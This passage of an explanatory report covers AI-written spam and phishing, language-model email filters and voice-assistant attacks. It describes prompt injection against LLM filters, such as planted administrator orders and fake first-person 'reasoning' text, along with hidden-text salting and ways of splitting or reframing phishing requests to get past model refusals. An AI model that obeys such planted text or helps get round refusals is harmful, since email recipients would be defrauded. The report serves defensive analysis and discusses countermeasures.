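A filter could instead try to detect machine-written text and treat it as suspicious. This might have worked when few people used language models for email. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) points out that these models are especially useful to people who write in a second language or don't know the local business etiquette. A filter that penalised machine-written text would block many of their messages.

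Even a perfect detector of text written by language models would have this problem. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 legitimate emails, 300 of them written by language models, and 20 phishing emails, 16 of them written by language models. The detector would flag 316 emails, about 95 percent of them legitimate, and miss the four phishing emails written by people.

Yahoo's false alarms in the Teesside test may be an example of this, though the sending accounts could also explain them. Chen and colleagues found a related problem with signs of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or friendliness. In human-written email, these were consistently stronger in phishing than in legitimate messages. Language models made both kinds of email more persuasive, but often had a larger effect on the legitimate ones, which removed most of the difference.

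Signs of machine writing could still count a little toward a spam score, particularly if a sender's style changes suddenly. But spammers can try to remove these signs, as TheMailer's option is meant to do, and honest senders have no reason to.

### Judging the request

Rewriting changes a message's wording but keeps its request, so a filter could try to identify what the sender wants the recipient to do. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) describes one such attempt, by Proofpoint, to detect phishing by its intent.

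Recent language models seem fairly good at catching rewritten spam. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had a language model write six new versions of each of 3,300 emails, with different lengths and company names but the same intent. They asked two models to sort the originals and the new versions into phishing, other spam and valid email. Qwen-2.5-72B, the older model, was less accurate on the rewritten emails, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was as accurate as before or up to 2 percentage points more accurate. Given only the subject and text, Qwen mistook 1,190 phishing emails for valid ones and Gemini mistook 33.

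Gemini recognised only 29 percent of ordinary spam and Qwen only 25 percent, and most of the rest passed as valid email. Some people welcome an advertisement that others consider spam, so its text doesn't always show whether it is spam. Judging an email by what it requests is therefore much more promising against phishing than against unwanted advertising.

Phishing can be hard to detect from the text alone, because a supplier who has changed banks sends much the same message as a fraudster posing as that supplier. The filter would need information from outside the email, such as whether the company has dealt with this sender before and whether the new account belongs to the supplier. In data from the security company Cofense, 18 percent of malicious emails in 2025 were conversational attacks, which ask for a reply or a routine business action and usually contain no link or attachment.

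### Checking the sender and the link

Besides the text, the most useful evidence for a filter is information about the sender, because a language model can't change where a message came from. Headers kept SpamAssassin's failure rate below 10 percent in Josten and Weis's experiment, and Microsoft relied partly on sender and link reputation against the 2026 campaign that used invisible characters.

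Filters can also use links to detect a campaign in which every message is different. According to Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026), 76 percent of the initial malicious links in Cofense's 2025 data appeared only once, so a list of known bad links would have missed them. But 94 percent of those links used infrastructure that Cofense had seen before, so a filter that scores the servers and domains behind a link can still recognise it.

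Toth and colleagues tested whether their models did better when also given each email's sender, links and attachment names. Qwen mistook 882 phishing emails for valid ones, down from 1,190, and Gemini mistook 13, down from 33. Gemini also flagged fewer valid emails as phishing. However, the test favoured this extra information, because the researchers had required the rewritten phishing emails to use deceptive or invented domains, while spam and valid emails could use real ones. The models recognised even less of the spam than before, perhaps because they could now see senders that looked respectable.

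Attackers can exploit an established sender's good reputation by breaking into a real person's account or using a legitimate mailing service. AegisAI's *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026), a press release from an email security company, states that 72.6 percent of the AI-written attacks that got through had passed email authentication, which doesn't check whether a message is safe. SpamGPT is designed to send through trusted services such as Amazon's and to rotate between many mail servers. Renting or stealing good accounts costs more than rewriting text, and a provider can close an account as soon as recipients complain.

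### Refusing to write it

Companies that run language models can block requests to rewrite spam. Josten and Weis sent GPT-4o the same requests they had sent GPT-3.5, which had accepted most of them. GPT-4o blocked nearly 95 percent, so spammers in 2024 had a clear reason to use the older model.

Refusals by language models are harder to rely on now. Much of the work spammers want done, such as making a business email more polite, looks harmless without context. Chen and colleagues describe attackers who split a phishing request into innocent-looking parts or present it as security research. In the AgentPhishing experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the phishing emails, although with fictional companies and placeholder secrets. Spammers can also download an open model and run it themselves, so no company can see or block their requests.

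A company that runs a model as an online service can see the customer's instructions as well as the finished email, while a mail provider sees only the email. The company may therefore detect a customer who keeps revising the same bank notice. TheMailer depends on its customers' accounts with AI companies, so those companies could close the accounts they catch. The kit's users could then open new ones or switch to an open model, which would take some time and might make the emails worse.

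## What happens when the filter is itself a language model?

A mail provider can also use a language model to judge incoming email. Unlike the filters in earlier sections, it needs no training on sorted mail. The developer writes instructions, called the system prompt, the software adds the email below them, and the model replies with a verdict. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) asked each model for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason.

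### What the model gains and what it costs

A language model's main advantage as a filter is that it can use the meaning of a message. An offer to pay the reader and a demand for payment may contain the same words, so a filter that only counts words can't tell them apart. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, used GPT-5.1 to sort 2.9 million real phishing emails by theme and by what they asked the reader to do. Its F1 score was about 0.99 on both tasks, measured against labels that two researchers had agreed on for a random sample. This shows that the model can identify a request, but every email in the study was phishing, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would flag legitimate email.

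The reasons a language model gives for its verdict help a security analyst check it. They can also mislead, because a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

Malik and colleagues tested three language models on 1,500 emails. The models took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per email and cost $0.03 to $0.10 per 1,000 emails. A second's delay hardly matters for email, but at those prices a provider that handles a billion messages a day would pay roughly $32,000 to $102,000 a day. The models saw only a few facts about each message, such as the sender, the subject and the number of spelling mistakes, so full emails would cost more and the test is a poor guide to accuracy. On average, about a third of the emails the models flagged were legitimate.

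To save money, Malik and colleagues suggest a cheaper first stage that settles clear cases and sends only doubtful ones to a language model, but they did not test this. It works only if the first stage's probability estimates reliably identify the doubtful cases. The four systems they tested, including a cheaper one that returns no explanations, gave poor estimates, which differed from the actual share of phishing by 16 to 22 percentage points on average.

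### False alarms in English and other languages

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 with a framework called LLM-PEA. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails, the models were right 95, 94 and 88 percent of the time, respectively. Phishing is much rarer in a real inbox, so the researchers also used a set of 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails, in English and in three translations. The models caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in every language, but their false positive rates varied widely:

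| Model | English | Bangla | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 30.6% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 44.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% |

Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for a filter that handles a lot of email. Suppose a company receives 900,000 legitimate emails and 100,000 phishing emails. A filter with a 2.4 percent rate would raise 21,600 false alarms, compared with 90,000 at GPT-4o's rate and about 217,000 at Grok-3's. If the 2.4 percent filter catches eight in nine phishing emails, about one in five of its alarms is false. With only 10,000 phishing emails, about 70 percent would be false.

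The 2.4 percent is four emails out of 170. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.9 percent, or about 8,000 to 53,000 false alarms. The results for other languages come from translated emails, and awkward translations may have made the models more likely to flag them. Mail written by native speakers might cause fewer false alarms.

### The same model with different instructions

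*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models, including several newer ones, with ten sets of instructions. Each model acted as an email assistant that had to follow the links in a message or block it, which is close to a filter's decision. The 2,000 test emails were synthetic, but the phishing ones contained real malicious links.

The instructions often mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1 percent of phishing when its instructions put security first and 97 percent when they put efficiency first. But security-first instructions made the models block 57 percent of legitimate email on average.

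Litvak got much better results when the instructions named specific signs to look for, above all whether the sender's domain matched the links' domain. The table compares the average for six general sets of instructions with the best of the more specific sets.

| Model | Phishing caught, general | Legitimate blocked, general | Phishing caught, specific | Legitimate blocked, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
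| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 70% | 90% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 11% | 96% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72% | 25% | 97% | 5% |

The low false positive rates depend heavily on the test emails, because the domains matched in 98.4 percent of the legitimate ones. In real mail they often differ, for example when a colleague shares a Google document. Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, and the instruction to compare domains made GPT-4o-mini block 72 and Grok 4.1 block 89.

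An attacker can also register a domain for about $10 a year and use it for both the sender and the link. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 caught only 48 percent of 73 such emails, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 14 percent. The explanations the models generated for letting these emails through usually mentioned the matching domains. After Litvak added a warning that a matching domain could still be malicious, GPT-5.2 caught 99 percent of these emails but also blocked 36 percent of legitimate mail.

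How well later models detect phishing emails also depends on how the emails frame their requests. In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught only a quarter of phishing emails written with persuasion techniques that included presenting the request as part of work already under way. It caught all the emails that used authority and urgency instead of that framing. The batches were small, but the result suggests that models still recognise old-fashioned pressure more easily than a routine-looking request.

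### Instructions addressed to the filter

The sender of an email can also try to control the filter by putting instructions in the message. This is prompt injection, and it exploits the same weakness that lets a calendar invitation or an altered recording control an assistant. An attacker has less to gain from a filter that can only return a verdict, since the worst outcome is a wrong verdict or none.

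Hasan and colleagues tested prompt injection on phishing emails that all three of their models had previously caught. They had GPT-4o rewrite the emails in polished business language, which left 189 usable messages. They then added six kinds of text to each message, such as a fake order from an administrator or a note that a security system had already verified the message. The table shows how many emails the models missed.

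| Model | Rewritten only | Rewritten, with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% |

For two of the three models, the planted text seems to have backfired. Claude missed 24 of the 189 rewritten emails (13%), but only 33 of the 1,134 that also contained planted text (3%). Ordinary mail rarely includes a sentence telling a filter to call it safe, so the models may have treated it as a sign that the email was unsafe.

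In a second test, Hasan and colleagues added one kind of instruction to 1,000 original phishing emails. GPT-4o missed 4.2 percent, Claude 1.3 percent and Grok-3 12.3 percent. They don't report how many of the same emails the models missed without the instruction, but the models' overall error rates on the balanced set were 5, 6 and 12 percent, so the instruction may have had little effect. They conclude that attacks succeed 10 to 40 percent of the time, but the highest rate in their detailed results is 12.7 percent.

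These were simple, fixed sentences, so the results don't show how well a filter would work against an attacker who kept refining the text. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) found that prompt injection worked even against state-of-the-art models that judge phishing websites. Some of their attacks presented the site as a training exercise. Others tried to make the model refuse to answer, reply in the wrong format or produce so much text that it ran out of space. An email filter could face the same attacks, so its developer has to decide what happens when the model gives no usable verdict. If the software delivers the email in that case, an attacker can get it through just by preventing a usable verdict.

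Criminals have tried direct prompt injection in real email. Sublime Security's *Adversarial ML extortion with LLM manipulation tactics* describes an extortion message that contained commands and was designed to evade a language model. Sublime, which sells email security, later found a more elaborate attempt in a campaign to steal passwords. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that the emails contained text disguised as browser data and written in the first person, as if an AI assistant were describing its own task. The attackers apparently wanted the filter to mistake this text for its own reasoning and overlook the malicious link. Sublime's filter flagged the emails, partly because of the planted text.

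### Harmless text that dilutes the evidence

Few of the attempts that Sublime sees openly give the model commands. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott put the share at less than 1 percent. Attackers usually hide a large amount of innocent text in a phishing email so that the message as a whole seems harmless. Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it is closer to the good-word attack on early spam filters.

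One of their examples was a fake warning about cloud storage that hid the text of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size letters. Another, which posed as a healthcare announcement, hid a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Sublime's system caught both. "We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew in May 2026, but could imagine a case in which it would. Wescott had seen a few dozen distinct examples that week. Sublime can report only on the mail it examines, and it might never have noticed an attack that succeeded.

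The method soon appeared on a much larger scale. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), published in July, reports more than a million phishing emails since April that offered gift cards or expiring reward points. Their hidden text included stories and project notes. The senders hid it in several ways at once, so that it would stay invisible if one failed. Barracuda warns that language models make it easy to write a different hidden story for every email. The figure counts attacks Barracuda detected, and the company gives no success rate against any filter.

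Hidden text should have less effect on a language model than on a word counter. A language model can recognise that a story has nothing to do with a request for a password, and Sublime's model correctly described the novel as irrelevant text meant to evade filters. But a language model may still misjudge a message's purpose if most of what it reads is harmless. Barracuda gives the example of a 20-word link in a 400-word story, where the visible text is less than 5 percent of the total.

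In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained two much older models, GPT-2 and BERT, to detect spam, then tested them on spam containing added words typical of legitimate mail. They found these words with a simpler classifier and added them either as a list or in sentences. The table shows the range of results across both models and two email collections.

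| Position of the added text | Spam missed |
|---|---|
| None added | 0–11% |
| Beginning | 100% |
| After the first sentence | 27–53% |
| After the second sentence | 10–38% |
| End | 1–12% |

Tang and Li suggest that early text shapes how a model interprets what follows. A simpler explanation is that the models read only the first 32 tokens of each message, so text at the beginning could push the spam past that limit. This would also explain why BERT did as badly as GPT-2, even though BERT uses the words on both sides of each word. Current models can read far longer messages, but a provider that shortens emails to save money could recreate the problem.

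The same study includes what Tang and Li call a poisoning attack, although nobody corrupted the training data. They trained the models on one collection of email and tested them on another. GPT-2 trained on a linguistics mailing list missed 32 percent of the spam among the Enron emails and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the legitimate ones. When they trained it on Enron mail, both rates were below 2 percent. This shows that a filter may work poorly on unfamiliar mail, but not what a deliberate poisoner could achieve.

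### Showing the model what the recipient sees

A filter can remove hidden text before the language model reads the email. This is harder than removing invisible characters, because ordinary letters can be hidden in many ways. Park and colleagues deleted any text that an email's code marked as hidden. That rule alone would miss both of Sublime's examples, which used letter size and colour to hide the text.

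A more general method is to read the email as displayed, which also handles invisible characters. *VBSF* (2025) proposes a spam filter that does this and passes the text to several classifiers. This method requires more computation, and software may still read faint or tiny text that a person would overlook. The filter also has to open attachments. Park and colleagues found that emails with PDFs had much shorter messages, because the PDF often contained the whole story, such as a fake invoice with a phone number to call.

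The hidden text can also help identify spam. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that hidden content is far more common in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate email. Some legitimate senders also hide text, for example to control the inbox preview, so a filter should not block a message just because it contains hidden text. The filter could give the language model only the visible text and separately measure how much text is hidden. Underhill (2026) quotes similar advice from a Barracuda analyst in *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting*.

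In the password-stealing campaign that Sublime reported, the planted text was in small grey type below a long blank space. Removing hidden text would not have removed it, because a recipient who scrolled down could have read it.

### Separating instructions from the email

The developer can mark where the email begins and ends, and tell the model to treat everything inside as evidence. Park and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 such an instruction but did not test whether it stopped prompt injection. Koide and colleagues went further with their website detector, using unpredictable boundary markers so that an attacker could not easily fake the end of the untrusted text. They also gave the model a list of well-known brands' real domains and rejected replies in the wrong format.

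Together, these measures reduced the success of prompt injection on several models, including in tests with real phishing sites, but Koide and colleagues acknowledge that the models remain susceptible. A model may not follow an instruction to ignore planted text, and a similar warning did little against altered recordings. The format check is more dependable because ordinary software enforces it, but it can't detect a wrong verdict in the right format.

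### Using the verdict as one signal

Some phishing emails contain too little evidence for any model to catch them by reading only the message. Litvak chose ten that had already fooled three models despite the warning about matching domains, and tested the same models again. They let through seven to nine of the ten. GPT-4o-mini called an attacker-registered domain "established", although it could not look up the domain's age. Litvak recommends giving models outside evidence, such as registration dates, lists of known threats and the results of opening a link in an isolated environment.

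Wescott likewise advises companies to treat a language model as one layer of security. Sublime caught the fake storage warning partly because the sender was new to the recipient and the links were suspicious, and the hidden newsletter could not change either fact.

As with voice checks, what an attacker gains by fooling the model depends on how the filter uses the model's verdict. An attacker who can always fool the model gets every message through if a "safe" verdict overrides the other checks, but still has to get past those checks if the verdict can only add a reason to block a message.

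A model that can block messages on its own adds its false alarms to those of the other checks. A provider could therefore block a message the model flags only when other evidence supports the verdict, and otherwise deliver it with a warning or have a person review it.

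## How often do these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

Criminals regularly use hidden text, invisible characters and AI-written prose in real email, and security companies have counted some of these emails. The public record for voice assistants contains accidents and an advertising stunt, but no confirmed crime that used an inaudible command or an altered recording.

### Estimating how much spam AI writes

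*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) provides the most careful estimate. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. Co-author Asaf Cidon explains in Security MEA's *Half of Emails In Spam Mailbox Were Generated By Email Scammers* that this is difficult because researchers can see an attack but not how someone produced it.

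People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so if a detector of AI text flags one, that is a false positive. The researchers calibrated three detectors on those emails and on AI-written ones they generated. All three showed a rise in AI-written emails after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one put AI's share in April 2025 at no less than about 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted contact, such as a manager or supplier, to obtain money or documents. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, AI's share of spam rose sharply in March 2024 and has fluctuated since July of that year.

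The general method for correcting a detector's errors is simple. Let q be the share of emails it flags, s the share of AI-written emails it catches and f its false positive rate. The true share p of AI-written email satisfies q = s·p + f·(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a detector flags 51 percent of emails, catches 90 percent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written ones. The true share of AI-written email is then 56 percent. A detector with very few false positives therefore tends to underestimate that share, because it misses some AI-written email.

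But researchers can only measure f reliably on email from before ChatGPT. If human spammers have since changed their style, perhaps by imitating AI-written messages, f may have risen. If f were 20 percent, the same calculation would give a true share of 44 percent. A change in human style is unlikely to explain most of the increase, but it could mean that AI writes slightly less than half of spam rather than slightly more.

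Such measurements will probably become harder. Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* cites a 2024 proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that limits how well any detector can separate human from AI text. The probability that it rates a random AI-written text as more suspicious than a random human-written one is at most

½ + D − D²/2,

where D measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If D falls to 0.2, the limit is 0.68, and guessing would score 0.5. A weak detector can still estimate AI's share of a large collection, but s − f is then small, so slight errors in either rate greatly change the answer.

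Barracuda's own summary, *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, is less cautious. It drops "at least" from the 51 percent and adds that AI probably wrote most of the average junk folder. The study covers only email that one company detected, mostly sent to countries where English is widely spoken. The 51 percent also includes text that a person may have drafted and a language model polished.

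### Caught spam and delivered spam

Because the study contains only email that Barracuda detected, it can't show how much AI-written spam got through. Suppose a filter has caught 1,000 spam messages, of which AI wrote 510 and people wrote 490. Very different filters could have produced that result:

| What the filter catches | AI-written spam missed | Human-written spam missed | AI's share of missed spam |
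|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of both kinds | 5 | 5 | 51% |
| 60% of AI-written, 99% of human-written | 340 | 5 | 99% |

If AI-written spam evades the filter more often, the 51 percent also understates AI's share of all spam.

In July 2026, Barracuda reported a million emails with hidden text, but this count likewise covers only emails it had detected. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, however, presents them as attacks that got past the filters.

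### Better English or a way past the filter?

A spammer who uses a language model may only want better English. Hao says in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors, but in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) he says that they mainly use it to improve the quality of their emails, without changing their strategy. The emails better support the second statement. Barracuda found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, which would help a spammer who writes English poorly whether or not it affected the filter.

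Hao and colleagues also found multiple versions of the same message. Barracuda compares this to A/B testing, in which marketers send different versions of an advertisement to see which works best, but the emails are not evidence that anyone compared the results. Varied wording can also stop a filter from recognising copies of a known message, and spammers were trying to do this long before ChatGPT. The Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam in the late 2000s, used templates to generate highly varied messages.

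In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the rewritten phishing messages that two detectors missed used less urgent language than those they caught. If spammers were systematically searching for wording that filters miss, their AI-written emails might also be less urgent than human-written ones. Barracuda found no significant difference in urgency between the two. This is weak evidence against such a search, because messages that got past filters would be missing from Barracuda's data.

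Tricks that do nothing for the reader are much clearer evidence of intent. Park and colleagues describe invisible text as routine in phishing emails. Phishers also put links into QR codes, which a filter that reads only text can't follow. Microsoft detected 7.6 million phishing emails with QR codes in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March. The March figure was only about 0.7 percent of the 2.6 billion email phishing threats it detected that month. Microsoft also saw attackers switch quickly between types of attachment, apparently to find out which ones got past email defences.

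### Later counts of AI-assisted phishing

Hoxhunt, which trains employees to recognise phishing, has data on some of the email that Hao and colleagues could not see. In *Phishing Trends Report*, Baker and Cartier (2026) analysed samples of phishing that employees reported after it had passed their companies' filters.

| Email examined | Date | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught by Barracuda | April 2025 | at least 51% |
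| Business email compromise caught by Barracuda | April 2025 | at least 14% |
| Phishing reported to Hoxhunt | November 2025 | 4% |
| Phishing reported to Hoxhunt | December 2025 | 56% |
| Phishing reported to Hoxhunt | January 2026 | 40% |

Hoxhunt's figure was below 5 percent in every month from January to November 2025, including April, when Barracuda's figure for spam was 51 percent. The two groups looked for different things, so the gap does not show that filters were catching nearly all AI-written email. Hoxhunt's analysts looked for surface signs such as emojis, boxes with rounded corners and tidy labels in the code of the email or the page it linked to. They could therefore miss an AI-written email in plain text, which would have few of these signs, or count a human-written email that linked to an AI-made page.

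The rise from 4 to 56 percent in a month probably reflects a few large campaigns or a popular new template, since criminals are unlikely to have all changed their habits at once. November's sample was also smaller than the later ones. The emails were mostly polished versions of familiar scams. Many came from templates that were supposed to fill in the victim's details automatically, and some reached people with a placeholder such as "##victimdomain##" still in the text. A fifth of the AI-assisted emails from November and December used open redirects, which are links to a trusted site that forwards the visitor elsewhere. These can hide the real destination from both the reader and the filter.

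KnowBe4, another training company, puts the share of phishing attacks that are "AI driven" much higher, at 86 percent for 2026. That phrase could include attacks in which AI helped with research or code but did not write the email, so the figure is not comparable with Barracuda's.

The messages themselves help explain the low share for business email compromise. In Microsoft's data for early 2026, 82 to 84 percent of the opening messages were generic, such as "Are you at your desk?" A language model can hardly improve on that sentence, and five or six words contain very little evidence for a detector of AI text to use.

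### Speakers that answered the television

The best-known case of someone deliberately activating other people's voice assistants is a 15-second television commercial that Burger King broadcast in April 2017. An actor in it said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers in viewers' homes read out the start of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. People soon edited the article to add false and insulting descriptions, which changed what the speakers read out. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the commercial. Burger King then broadcast a version with a different voice, which activated the speakers again.

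This was a technically unsophisticated black-box attack. The command was audible, the devices did not check who was speaking, and Google's first fix covered only one recording. The attack did little harm because the command was only a request for information.

The San Diego broadcast about a dollhouse earlier that year was an accident, but it involved a purchase. In the UK, a viewer complained that a television advertisement for Amazon's Echo Dot had made their device order cat food. The advertising regulator cleared the advertisement in 2018, on the grounds that a purchase could not go through without the account owner's knowledge.

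Amazon responded by storing acoustic fingerprints, compact descriptions of particular recordings, so that Alexa can ignore known advertisements. For other broadcasts, its servers check for the same audio arriving from many devices at once and stop further devices from responding. Amazon has said this works for as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices. This method suits live television much better than online video, which people watch at different times, and it can't detect a command played to a single home.

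### No confirmed crimes with hidden sound

There is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal controlling someone's voice assistant with ultrasound, a laser or a recording altered to mislead a speech recogniser. Researchers carried out the demonstrations in earlier sections, usually on their own devices. Fraudsters do use cloned voices to persuade relatives or employees to send money, but these scams fool people rather than voice assistants.

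Email is different, with documented examples that include the 2026 campaign with invisible characters and the kits that rewrite spam.

### What an attempt costs

Costs explain much of this difference. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns v when it succeeds, the attacker makes money on average when

p·v > c, or p > c/v.

In a field experiment with 7,741 participants, described by the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, automatically writing a personalised phishing email cost about $0.03. If a successful attack earns $500, the attacker breaks even with one victim in about 17,000 emails. An attacker who has to spend an hour near someone's home with an ultrasonic loudspeaker, and values that hour at $50, needs one attempt in ten to succeed. The $500 and $50 are invented, but the real gap is also likely to be large. Cidon told Columbia Magazine that phishing is profitable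 even though it fails to trick most people, because it costs so little to send.

Personalised phishing in the BIFOLD experiment got 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing, but it isn't always worth the extra cost. If one generic email in 100,000 earns $500, the average return is half a cent per email. Multiplying that by 2.4 adds 0.7 cents, much less than the 3 cents that personalisation costs. If one in 10,000 succeeds, personalisation adds 7 cents, well above its cost. This assumes that victims and earnings rise in proportion to clicks, but it helps explain why criminals might still send generic messages in bulk. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that AI automation could raise the profitability of large campaigns by up to 50 times. In that study, 54 percent of recipients clicked when the emails were fully automated, the same share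 as when human experts wrote them.

A spammer can also test messages on real filters within minutes. An attacker using sound can buy the same model of speaker and practise on it, but can't reproduce the victim's room, the position of the device or the noise at the time. Most sound attacks also require access to something:

| Method | What the attacker needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through air or a table | Equipment near the device | Usually one home or office at a time |
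| Laser | A clear view of the microphone | One device at a time |
| Near-ultrasound in a video or app | An audience that plays it loudly enough | Compression, volume and distance |
| Song with a hidden command | An audience near a suitable assistant | Differences between recognisers and rooms |

An attack hidden in a popular video or song could reach many people cheaply, but the same recording would have to work on many devices. The rewards are also uncertain. An attacker gains nothing by making a speaker order goods that are delivered to its owner. Opening a smart lock is useful only to someone who can get to the door, and breaking a window may be easier.

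Audio-language models could make sound attacks easier, because an attacker can practise on a downloaded model and then send the recording as a file instead of playing it aloud in a room. If the assistant can send email, a successful attack may also gain the attacker far more than one that switches on a light.

### Why missing reports are weak evidence

A victim of an inaudible attack may never know it happened. If a garage door opens, the owner may blame a faulty remote control or a family member. The assistant's history might show the request, but it would look much like a genuine one. An investigator would need the original recording to look for traces of ultrasound or a perturbation, and the device may not have kept the necessary frequencies.

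Recipients can forward spam, and security companies examine billions of emails. There is no comparable public count of suspicious commands to voice assistants. The manufacturers are best placed to produce one, but searching customers' recordings would raise privacy problems.

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG, 2026), which collects reports from companies and the public, received reports of 81,710 phishing email campaigns in the third quarter of 2025, 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026 and 83,951 in the second. The group notes that email systems sometimes prevent people from forwarding phishing messages to it, so blocked reports may explain some of the apparent fall between the first two figures.

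The absence of reports is stronger evidence against many attacks than against a few. Suppose each attack on a voice assistant has a 1 percent chance of leading to a public report, independently of the others. The chance of no reports after n attacks is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent for 100 attacks but only about 0.004 percent for 1,000. If the chance of a report is instead 1 in 1,000, the chance of no reports after 1,000 attacks is 37 percent. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread attacks that cause visible harm, such as thousands of unwanted purchases. It is much weaker evidence against a few quiet attacks on carefully chosen people, for which attackers could also most easily justify the effort of getting equipment close to a device.
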